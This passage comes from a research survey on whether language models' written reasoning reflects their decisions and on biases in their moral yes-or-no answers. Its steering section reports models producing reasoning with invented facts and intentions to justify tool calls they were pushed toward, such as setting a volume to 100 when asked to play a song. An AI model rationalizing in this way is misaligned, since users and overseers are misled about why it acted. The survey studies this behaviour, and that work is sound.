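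How much an answer depends on the reasoning also varies between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors late in the reasoning, with three or four steps to go, carried through to the answer 4.8% of the time on school mathematics, 25.9% on MMLU and 38.1% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Over all tasks, early errors carried through 33.5% of the time and late errors 22.5%, although differences in difficulty explain much of this gap. A surface cue that changes one sentence of the reasoning could therefore change the answer in some tasks but not in others.

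Cutting off replies at a token limit can make reasoning look more helpful than it is. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The model wrongly recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled replies, depending on the system prompt, and switching on its thinking mode hardly helped. In a first run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the rate with thinking was only 45% to 95%, but 31 replies had reached the limit before giving an answer and so were not counted as wrong.

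Comparing long and short reasoning is also risky. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' values distort their numerical estimates, found that longer reasoning went with less bias in most models. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the unwelcome side of a threshold. The length was therefore partly a result of the bias, so we can't conclude from the correlation that more reasoning would reduce it.

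### Choices that come before the reasoning

If a model's reasoning sometimes defends a choice it has already made, researchers may be able to detect that choice before the reasoning begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such choices in decisions about tool use. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a request and a list of functions, and each model had to decide whether to call one. They applied a linear probe to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the first token of reasoning.

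AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Its accuracy dropped shortly after the reasoning began and was nearly perfect at the end. The decision the probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read afterwards more than 80% of the time.

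Esakkiraja and colleagues then computed a steering vector from the same early states and used it to push models toward or away from a tool call. They report that steering changed 7% to 79% of decisions. At the strongest settings with reasoning switched on, it changed 11% to 79%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated task changed no decisions.

The reasoning often justified the new decision. One user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only function available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the function didn't match the request but that the user must want the volume changed, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning. On one benchmark, their classifications matched for 58 cases in which steering had induced Qwen to call a tool. In 53 of these, they classified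 the reasoning as containing invented facts or intentions that supported the call.

Steering the models away from a tool call led to hesitant reasoning more often than to invented justifications. On the same benchmark, the judges agreed on 27 such reversals in Qwen and classified 18 of them as longer deliberation with more hedging. In GLM on the other benchmark, the reasoning wavered in 24 of 39 reversals. Rationalization was thus common mainly when steering toward a call, perhaps because it's easier to invent a missing detail that permits a call than a reason against making an obvious call.

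The researchers took the steering vector from the moment before the reasoning, but they added it while the model processed the prompt and at every token it wrote afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate that moment, because the vector could have changed each sentence of the reasoning, or the final action directly. On one benchmark, the strongest steering changed 62% of Qwen's decisions toward a tool call with reasoning and 29% without it. The reasoning may have amplified the vector's early effect, or it may have given the vector hundreds more tokens to act on.

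Similar results exist for ordinary questions. Jo reports that Cox and colleagues (2026) predicted final answers from the last token before the reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and reversed more than half of the answers by steering.

### A decision that forms during the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B. The model followed a conversation between several people and had to decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a predictor that used only the text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

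The comparison with a text-only predictor matters because the decision can be predictable from the prompt alone. If a user asks for the weather and the available tools include a weather function, almost any reader could predict a tool call. A probe could then succeed by detecting that the function matches the request, whether or not the model has made a decision.

With reasoning switched off, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned. Mendi and Bent tested how much of this difference came from the content of the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing text with neutral filler changed even more, so disturbing the usual format caused much of the effect. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back toward those the model made with all of it, a modest but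 statistically reliable effect of content.

In a version of the model trained to give the decision directly, a probe could read the decision at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. Training can therefore make a model decide early, and two models with the same architecture can differ in when they decide.

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement with the tool study. Matching a request to a function is simple enough for a model to do while reading the prompt. Judging whether a group has made an error worth correcting is harder, and without reasoning this model hardly distinguished the cases.

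Even simple arithmetic shows a range. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, made Qwen3-4B write a few lines before a yes-or-no verdict. At each token, they calculated how probable the model would find each complete verdict if it came next:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

The model counted as committed once δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and stayed on that side until the verdict appeared. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict.

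When the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in the standard version it committed to a verdict about 26 tokens into its reply and stated it after about 43. When it had to say which of two sums was larger, it committed after about 5 tokens. The written steps seem to have helped produce the first decision, while the model seems to have nearly made the second before it started writing. In eight of the comparisons it got wrong, the model committed to the wrong verdict an average of about 19 tokens before stating it.

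### A readable answer may only be the next word

A probe that reads an answer from the middle of a model's reasoning may be detecting the option the model is about to mention rather than its decision. If the model is about to write "option B might work because", its state has to contain B, whatever it concludes later. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training two probes at the same positions, one for the candidate the model was about to mention and one for its final answer.

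One study used probes on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, at points where the reasoning was about to name a wrong candidate for the first time and had not yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Near the end of the reasoning, the probe could not read the final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but read it correctly 85.7% of the time one token before.

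They also replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. The name the model writes next can evidently change without affecting its final answer, at least in puzzles this model nearly always solves.

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, its final answer was much easier to read than the next letter. A probe beat its baseline by 40 points even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the right one 11.5%. The two experiments differ in model, task, type of probe and choice of positions, so it's unclear which difference reversed the result.

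The objection weakens some of the earlier claims much more than others. The tool probe first read the state before any reasoning, when the next words were likely to be something like "The user said" rather than a tool call. Its early success therefore needs another explanation, either a decision or a feature of the prompt that predicts one. The objection applies more strongly to the probe's nearly perfect score at the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to write the call.

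The same applies to the score of 0.976 in the speaking task, and Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end may recover what the model has just written. The weak score before the reasoning doesn't prove that the model was still undecided, since a linear probe could miss a decision encoded in another form. Their comparison with neutral filler is better evidence that the reasoning mattered, because it doesn't depend on a probe.

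The arithmetic study avoids the simple form of the problem because it measures how the model would answer instead of training a probe to predict the answer. But by the time δ settles, the reply may already contain the sum, in which case the verdict follows from the text.

A small result in the car-wash study goes against the objection. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Jo applied it to six replies just before they recommended driving, and for five of them its answer was "walk". The next word can't explain this, because it pointed toward driving. With only six replies, the result is only suggestive, and the oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. When it was given states that included the words of a recommendation to walk, its answers matched the recommendation in 2 of 16 cases for an open question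 and in 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

### Connecting an early choice to a surface cue

Even when a model does commit to an answer early, that does not show that a surface cue caused the commitment. A model that decides to call a weather function before it starts to reason may be relying on the request and the list of functions, as it should. The studies of tools, conversations, arithmetic and the car wash never changed a letter or an order to test whether the early choice would change. The portfolio and exam studies changed the order and allowed reasoning, but measured only the answers. Gupta and colleagues changed cues and examined the models' internals, but did not allow reasoning.

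A simple experiment could test whether option letters influence the written reasoning. The nurse prompt could list the two actions without letters and assign the letters only after the model has reasoned, so they can't affect the reasoning. If the model still prefers A as strongly as when the letters come first, the preference arises after the reasoning. If the preference shrinks, some of the original preference came through the reasoning. This test doesn't require access to the model's internal states, but it can't be adapted to position, since the actions have to come in some order.

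A second experiment exchanges the reasoning between two versions of the prompt. The researcher collects many samples of reasoning for each version, replaces phrases such as "option A" or "the first option" with the action itself, and inserts the edited text after the other version's prompt. Let L(p, r) be the average lead of reporting over talking when the model reads prompt p followed by reasoning written for prompt r. The total effect of the cue then splits into two parts:

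$$L(1,1) - L(2,2) = [L(1,1) - L(1,2)] + [L(1,2) - L(2,2)]$$

The first bracket changes only the reasoning, and the second changes only the prompt. In an invented example where L(1,1) is 4, L(1,2) is −1 and L(2,2) is −1.5, 5 logits of the 5.5-logit difference come through the reasoning. All the values should come from edited text, so that the editing itself doesn't create a difference.

If most of the effect comes through the reasoning, the next step is to find out whether it was present before the model wrote its first word. A researcher could train a probe at the end of the prompt to predict the chosen action, using dilemmas in which letters and places are balanced so that the probe can't succeed by detecting either. It should beat a predictor given only the text, and a second probe should check whether it merely detects the action that the reasoning will mention first. The researcher would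 then present new dilemmas in both versions and see whether the probe's output moves toward reporting when reporting gets the favoured letter or place.

To test whether this early lean affects the reasoning, the researcher would replace the states at the last few prompt tokens, in every layer, with those from the other version of the prompt, then let the model write without further changes. If the reasoning now supports the other action, the cue had already affected the choice by the end of the prompt. If nothing changes, the cue may still have had an effect, because each written token can attend to the original options and pick up their letters or order.

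A positive result would not show whether the model rates the favoured action more highly or is biased toward its letter. As with position bias, the researcher could reverse the question and ask which action the nurse should avoid. A model biased toward the letter should then produce reasons to avoid the same action it supported before.

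## Separating a moral judgment from the form of the answer

Researchers often test a model's moral judgment with a yes-or-no question, and the phrasing of the question can change the verdict. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with 490 human participants on realistic moral dilemmas. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not show. Because of this "yes-no bias", as Cheung and colleagues call it, a model can support an action under one phrasing and reject the same action under another. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did, but unlike the yes-no bias, that preference could be a moral view. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the yes-no bias also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas.

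Suppose a prompt describes the nurse's situation and ends with "Do you approve of reporting the error? Answer yes or no." If the model replies "no", it has given the negative verdict, used the word "no" and picked the option printed last. Any of the three could explain the reply, and repeating the question would not show which. Also asking "Do you oppose reporting the error?" helps a little, because a model with a firm view should say yes to one question and no to the other. A model that says no to both has a bias, but we still can't tell which of the three causes it, because the second "no" is again a negative verdict, the same word and the last option.

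Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, developed question forms that separate these influences. The title comes from the first version, of July 2026, which found no attachment to a verdict in any leading model. The revised version, of November, covers more models, including one with a strong attachment. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

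The study uses twenty dilemmas based on historical events, nineteen of which have the same story text as in Cheung and colleagues' work. Each dilemma pits an action favoured by weighing costs and benefits against one favoured by a moral rule. Huang gave them to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in the amount of reasoning requested. The main data are 1.35 million trials, each a new conversation with a single question.

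### Ratings as a reference point

To measure a bias in yes-or-no answers, a researcher needs an estimate of the model's view that doesn't depend on the words "yes" and "no". Huang therefore asked the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was. The questions came in 24 versions, combining two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings, both directions of the scale and both courses.

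The stance θ is the average difference between the ratings of the two courses, on a scale from −1 to +1. If a model rates the cost-benefit course 7 out of 10 and the rule-based course 4 out of 10, the stance for that pair is 0.3.

The stance varied little between versions of the question. After subtracting random variation, Huang found a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. Across dilemmas, each configuration's stances covered between 1.35 and 1.98 of the 2 available units. The ratings can therefore separate dilemmas on which a model has a clear stance from those on which it doesn't. They are less reliable for close cases, since a stance of 0.05 could easily change sign with another version of the rating question.

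Repeating one version many times would hide this uncertainty. In the median configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for only 9.8% of the variation between versions. In 40% of cases, the model gave the same rating on every repeat. A researcher who asked one question a hundred times could report a precise number that would change with a different scale or wording.

### Two numbers from a pair of questions

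Let $p_+$ be the probability that a model chooses the cost-benefit course when "yes" stands for it, as in "Do you approve?" Let $p_-$ be the probability that it chooses the same course when "no" stands for it, as in "Do you oppose?" Two combinations separate the preference from the bias:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

A model that always chooses the cost-benefit course has a z of 1 and a b of 0. A model that always answers "no" has a $p_+$ of 0 and a $p_-$ of 1, so its z is 0 and its b is −1. The share of "yes" answers over the two questions is (1 + b)/2. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of them, so its share is one half.

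Next, the researcher asks both questions again with "Answer no or yes". If the model favors the last option, the new order reverses the effect of position but leaves the effect of the word unchanged. The average of b over the two orders is therefore the word component, and half the difference between them is the position component. The two components add up to the total bias in the usual order.

The word component still combines the word "no" with the negative verdict. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with arbitrary labels, for example telling the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang reversed this code for half of the questions and also varied the printed order. Two verbs, two codes and two orders give eight versions. If the model still tends to affirm or deny when the results are averaged over all eight, that tendency can't come from a letter or a place in the list.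 This remaining tendency is called verdict attachment, and a positive value means that the model gives the affirmative verdict too often.

### Why a bias disappears on decided questions

Huang relates the ratings to the yes-or-no answers with a logistic formula:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

The susceptibility m is the size of the shift that the question's form causes, in the same units as the stance. The parameter s describes how sharply the model's answers change as its stance moves from one side to the other. A model with a small s is decisive, meaning it almost always gives the same verdict even when its stance is only slightly positive.

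Take a model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.3 and give it one close dilemma and one on which it has a strong view:

| Stance θ | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Preference z | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

On the close dilemma, the model usually chooses the cost-benefit course under one verb and usually rejects it under the other. On the decided dilemma, it nearly always chooses the same course under both verbs. Changing the verb shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both dilemmas, 2m/s or about 1.33, but this hardly changes the model's choices in the decided dilemma because the probabilities there are already close to 1.

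A small average bias can therefore mean that a model is insensitive to the form of the question, or that the dilemmas were easy for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both had total biases close to zero. For GPT-5.4-mini, 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close enough to a tie to reveal a bias, and the estimated m for the word was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09. Gemini had only three such dilemmas. Its fit suggests a substantial pull toward "no" and a smaller one toward the first option, but the interval for the pull toward "no" extends almost to zero. Gemini's low average bias is therefore weak evidence that it would be consistent on harder questions.

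Huang also tested whether the formula could predict results on ten new dilemmas, five of them about AI. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the formula used the new ratings to predict a word component of −0.44 and a position component of −0.37. The observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. For position, the average from the old dilemmas would have been a better prediction. The formula summarises average behaviour well, but this test gives little evidence that it can predict which dilemmas the form of the question affects most.

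### A pull toward "no" and a hidden pull toward affirming

The table shows the results for models without reasoning. Verdict attachment comes from the questions with A and B as labels, and the other columns come from the yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Total | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
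| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the largest total, a bias of −0.91. In the usual order, it said "yes" to only about 5% of the questions, although a consistent model would say it to half. With "no" printed first, its bias was −0.48 and it said "yes" to about 26%. Position therefore matters, but just over half of the bias remains when the order changes. The exact size is uncertain, because only 43% of the matched sets of questions had a usable answer in every version.

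Two results suggest that Sonnet did not answer "no" twice out of neutrality, although someone who neither approves nor opposes an action could honestly do so. A neutral model should still choose the label for "no" when letters replace the words, but Sonnet favoured the letter B whatever it stood for, with a label bias of −0.40 and almost no verdict attachment. This result covers only 11 dilemmas, again because many answers were unusable. When Huang asked the same configuration what it would do, it took a side in about 98% of its replies.

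GPT-5.6-Luna looks nearly unbiased on the yes-or-no questions, with a total of −0.08, but it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time on the questions with letters. Its stance and bias on the latter imply that it affirmed the verdict in about 57% of answers when asked whether it approved of the cost-benefit course, and in about 85% when asked whether it opposed it. A researcher who asked only about approval would therefore report a slight majority in favour, while one who asked only about opposition would report a large majority against. Combining both gives 36% in favour.

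A yes-or-no test can't separate a model's bias toward a word from its bias toward a verdict, even when the test's verbs and printed order are balanced, because "yes" stands for the affirmative verdict in every version. The test measures only the sum of the two biases. If Luna had a bias of 0.42 toward affirming and a bias of about the same size toward the word "no", the sum would be close to zero.

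Luna's results with other words cast some doubt on that explanation. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, with their meanings reversed in half of the questions, Luna hardly preferred either word. It favoured "I do" over "I do not" by 0.29. A strong preference for the English word "no" would therefore be surprising. Luna may instead affirm too often when translating its verdict into an unfamiliar code, in which case it may not show the same bias in ordinary yes-or-no answers.

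The attachment is at least consistent across codes. Huang found it with five pairs of labels, including numbers and plus and minus signs, at each of three reasoning settings. All 15 values were positive, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42.

But the attachment also depends on how the question switches from one course of action to the other. In a further experiment, Huang replaced the single change of verb with two different questions, one about each course. For the nurse, these could be "Should the nurse report the error?" and "Should the nurse talk to the colleague first?" Across the three pairs of labels Huang compared, Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.38–0.42 to 0.07–0.13, and none of the new values differed reliably from zero. A general change in the model over time is unlikely to explain the drop, because repeating identical prompts days later had changed Luna's average stance by only 0.001.

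Luna was still biased on the new questions. Its total on yes-or-no questions grew in size from −0.08 to −0.35, mostly because a pull toward "no" appeared. The same change of questions barely affected Sonnet 4.5's total, which was −0.96. Luna's +0.42 therefore applies to approve-or-oppose questions answered in a code and doesn't show a general tendency to agree. It doesn't indicate a moral position either, because the effect makes Luna affirm both approval and opposition.

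### What changed with reasoning

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. In Sonnet 4.5, the total bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, the word component from −0.70 to −0.15, and the position component from −0.21 to −0.07. Haiku's total bias shrank from −0.74 to −0.42, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04.

In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position component, from −0.13 to −0.02, but barely changed the word component, which was −0.15 without reasoning and −0.16 with it. Many replies from the reasoning version were first counted as unusable because the model had put its answer in bold with a full stop inside. Including them changes the word component to −0.11 and leaves position at −0.02, so reasoning still nearly removes the position component but leaves most of the word component.

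A more serious problem is that Huang collected the answers with maximum reasoning about two weeks after the others. In a separate comparison, an order effect in Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning roughly halved between June and August, although the model's name and settings were the same. A related measure of the pull toward "no" did not change. Some of the apparent effect of reasoning on position may therefore come from a change in the service that runs the model.

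The OpenAI models followed other patterns. GPT-5.4-mini's total went from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort, so a little reasoning made it less consistent. Luna's total hardly changed, at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22, an improvement that the total does not show.

The models often wrote no reasoning even when it was requested. At low effort, Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99.1% of calls, Sonnet 4.6 in 96.5% and Luna in 60.5%. Given a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven of them. Comparing these settings with reasoning turned off therefore reveals very little about what deliberation does.

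Luna's stable total probably has the same cause, at least in part. Even at high effort, Luna wrote no reasoning for 62% of the main yes-or-no questions, compared with 21% of the questions with letters. Its verdict attachment may have fallen because it reasoned about most of the questions with letters, while its total stayed the same because it answered most of the yes-or-no questions directly. A fair comparison of the effects would need questions on which the model wrote similar amounts of reasoning.

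### Answers in the model's own words

If labels and answer words cause the bias, a researcher can avoid them by letting the model answer freely. Huang asked 21 of the configurations to describe in their own words the one course of action they would take, without a yes, a no or a letter. Two other language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then classified each reply as favouring the cost-benefit course, the rule-based course or neither.

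Both classifiers found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both classified, and disagreed only about whether the model had made a choice. The classifiers could have been biased, but changing the order or names of their answer categories never reversed a choice. Huang also classified 120 difficult replies without seeing the classifiers' labels, and disagreed with one classifier about which course the model chose in a single reply.

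The dilemmas fell in much the same order in the free-text answers as in the ratings. Within each configuration, Huang correlated the stance in the free-text answers with θ across the dilemmas, and the median correlation was 0.87. The median correlation between the free-text answers and the balanced yes-or-no answers was also 0.87.

This is good evidence that the three methods measure something in common. Random answers, or answers that mainly followed the labels, would not rank the dilemmas so similarly. But a correlation ignores any constant difference between methods. If answering in free text shifted a model's stance toward the cost-benefit course by the same amount in every dilemma, the correlation would still be high, even though the model's verdict would change in some close dilemmas.

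It is also unclear how much of the agreement is specific to the model. A correlation of 0.87 means that the two measures share about 75% of their variation, while the ratings from the median pair of different configurations share about 70%. Part of the agreement within a model could therefore come from features of the stories that nearly all these models respond to in the same way. The comparison is rough because the free-text answers record only which course of action the model chose, and because some pairs of configurations belong to the same model.

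Gemini 3 Flash provides better evidence of a view specific to one model. Its ratings share only about 20% of their variation with the other models' ratings. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, its stance was +0.99, while most of the other configurations strongly took the opposite side. Its free-text answers correlated at 0.80 with its own ratings, and in free text it also chose the cost-benefit course on the dilemmas where it differed most from the others. A ranking shared by all the models can't explain that agreement.

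Free text is useful for testing values because it allows conditional answers. If a model's answer is to report the error unless the colleague agrees to report it, the researcher can record that the model has not fully chosen. The prompt in this study discouraged such answers by requiring a single course of action. The high share of clear choices therefore partly reflects the instructions and does not show that the models were certain.

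### Why the formula does not locate the bias

The main analysis covers only eighteen dilemmas, because several Claude configurations refused to answer two others about a veterinarian. Huang calculated the uncertainty by resampling dilemmas, and in simulations the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Running more than a million trials doesn't make up for having so few dilemmas. Large effects, such as Sonnet's bias toward "no", are still reliable with this few dilemmas, but estimates of small components near zero are not. The stories were also published before the study and may have been in the models' training data, and nobody knows how well any of the estimated sizes would hold for unfamiliar cases.

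A different limit concerns the origin of the bias. The formula adds m to the stance, which makes the bias look like something that the model applies after it has finished judging. The algebra doesn't imply this. As with the letter bonus in the nurse question, two different processes would give the same answers, here with m = 0.2 and s = 0.3:

- The phrasing changes the judgment. The model values the cost-benefit course at θ + 0.2 when "yes" stands for it and at θ − 0.2 when "no" does, and it reports each value faithfully.
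- The judgment stays at θ in both versions, and a later step adds a bonus of 0.67 to the log-odds of "yes".

The first fits the evaluation hypothesis and the second fits the selection hypothesis. Adding more dilemmas or repeats would not distinguish between them. Even a constant bonus could come from an early layer, since what a layer adds to the residual stream can persist to the final layer.

The stable ratings show that a model evaluates a dilemma similarly under many rating questions. Because they come from separate conversations, they do not settle whether the model computes the same evaluation when asked if it opposes the action.

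The fits with and without reasoning provide at most a weak clue. If the bias were a fixed bonus in log-odds, reasoning could make the model more decisive without changing the ratio m/s. Haiku's word component fits this pattern: m fell by 59% with reasoning, but the size of m/s was 1.11 without reasoning and 1.21 with it. The ratio fell from 0.91 to 0.44 for Haiku's position component and from 2.24 to 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5's word component, so neither fits. Some of these estimates are unreliable because too many answers were close to 0% or 100%.

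In the basic prompt forms, the answer instructions come after the story and the question. If these closed models attend only to earlier text, the effect of printed order must arise at the tokens of those instructions or later.

As with the space before the answer letter, it is unclear whether the cue affects how the model compares the two courses of action or only which word it chooses. The verb comes earlier, before the description of the action, so it could change how the model processes that description.

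Settling this requires a model whose internal states researchers can read and change. In an earlier phase of the work, Huang found verdict attachment in two small open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (+0.29 with Chinese labels) and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B (+0.26 with A and B). A researcher could give either model the same dilemma once with "approve" and once with "oppose", ending both prompts with a request to rate the action from 0 to 10. Copying the internal states at the action's description from one prompt into the other would test whether the verb had changed an evaluation stored there. If the rating moved, the bias would extend beyond the choice of an answer.

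## Whether a stable preference lies beneath the answers

In Huang's study, ratings and free-text answers ranked the dilemmas in much the same order, which suggests that a model's views can stay the same when the form of the question changes. In other studies, some preferences reversed or disappeared when the form changed.

### Moral choices that reversed with the labels

In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto later gave language models similar dilemmas and reported their preferences on nine dimensions, such as age and the number of lives. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the test with Llama 2 7B and got nearly the same results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed.

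Much of this reversal came from how the dilemmas were built. With the new labels, nearly all of the model's valid answers were (B), the second option. That option spared the younger group in about three quarters of the dilemmas about age, so a model that always picked it would seem to favour the young even if it ignored age. Most other dimensions had similar imbalances, so a preference for (B) could look like a moral preference there too.

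Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and gave four open-weight models 16 versions of them, varying the labels, order, separators and some wording.

| Model | Choices changed by using "(A)" and "(B)" | Same choice in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 12.6% |

A model that guessed would make the same choice all 16 times in about 0.003% of dilemmas. The largest model did so in one in eight, so it was far from guessing, but its choice changed at least once in the rest. Oh and Demberg sampled the answers with some randomness, so a few would have changed even with an identical prompt.

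They attribute Mistral's answers to a preference for a label, but their results suggest that it prefers a position. Swapping only the labels changed 10% of its choices, while swapping the texts under fixed labels changed 78%. A model that followed the label would have changed its choice in both cases.

The instability also varied by type of choice. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving people rather than pets. Models chose accurately across versions of the prompt when no values competed, as when one option killed people and the other spared them.

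Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) found the same unevenness in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, which gave European survey questions in eight languages to more than thirty models and varied the answer order, the symbols and the prompt's last character. Larger instruction-tuned models were more consistent overall, but some questions produced total agreement within and between models while others produced disagreement. A model's reliability on one value is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on another.

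In recent models, the effects of option order and labels are mostly small. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 82.7% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 samples, 12 of which had the options in reverse order. The exception was gpt-5-mini, which favored the last option by up to 23 percentage points on yes-or-no questions and the first by 16 when it restated its view openly.

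### When a model may decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model ranked the countries unequally. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

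Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice largely created the preferences. They averaged ratings, whereas the original study calculated exchange rates between lives, so they did not test its exact figures. The neutral answers could also mean that GPT-4o learned to call all lives equal while keeping a slight lean that appears only when it can't give that answer. If "No preference" has a logit five points above every other answer, a lead of 0.5 for one country over another will almost never show in the model's answers.

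Which question format matters depends on what the model will be used for. A person who asks GPT-4o whose life is worth more can expect it to say that all lives are equal, if the question allows that answer. If a program forces it to pick one of two recipients, its choices might still tend to favor some recipients over others.

In *Mind the Gap* (a different paper from the one about the space before the answer letter), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first. The models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and these neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the total, depending on the model.

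They then compared each model's ranking of 16 values in these abstract questions with a ranking based on its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation was about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised it to about 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below in many models.

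The rankings leave out neutral answers, which probably explains both changes. In the abstract questions, this removes comparisons that a forced choice would settle almost arbitrarily, and the remaining firm ones predict behaviour better. In the dilemmas, it leaves many models with too few choices to rank 16 values, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean that their values contradict their choices. "Depends" is also a sensible answer to a general question about truthfulness and privacy. Forcing a choice always produces a complete ranking, but the ranking doesn't show which comparisons the model would have answered neutrally.

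When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, its choices did not reliably move closer to that ranking, and Claude models' choices moved further from it.

### One ranking or several

A model could also have firm preferences that do not fit into one ranking. Suppose each option has a single fixed score, and every choice compares two scores after adding independent random noise. If the model usually prefers i to j and j to k, then

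$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing i over j. A model that picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time should pick i over k at least 80% of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that seven open-weight models break this rule. Asked whom a car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. The violations remained when each prompt wording and option order was examined separately, so mixing formats can't explain them.

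Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on one of several rankings each time it chooses:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\, \sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) \right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ranking k, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of option i in that ranking, $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices made by coin flip, and σ is the logistic function. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the fit needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B, but only one for Gemma 4 31B.

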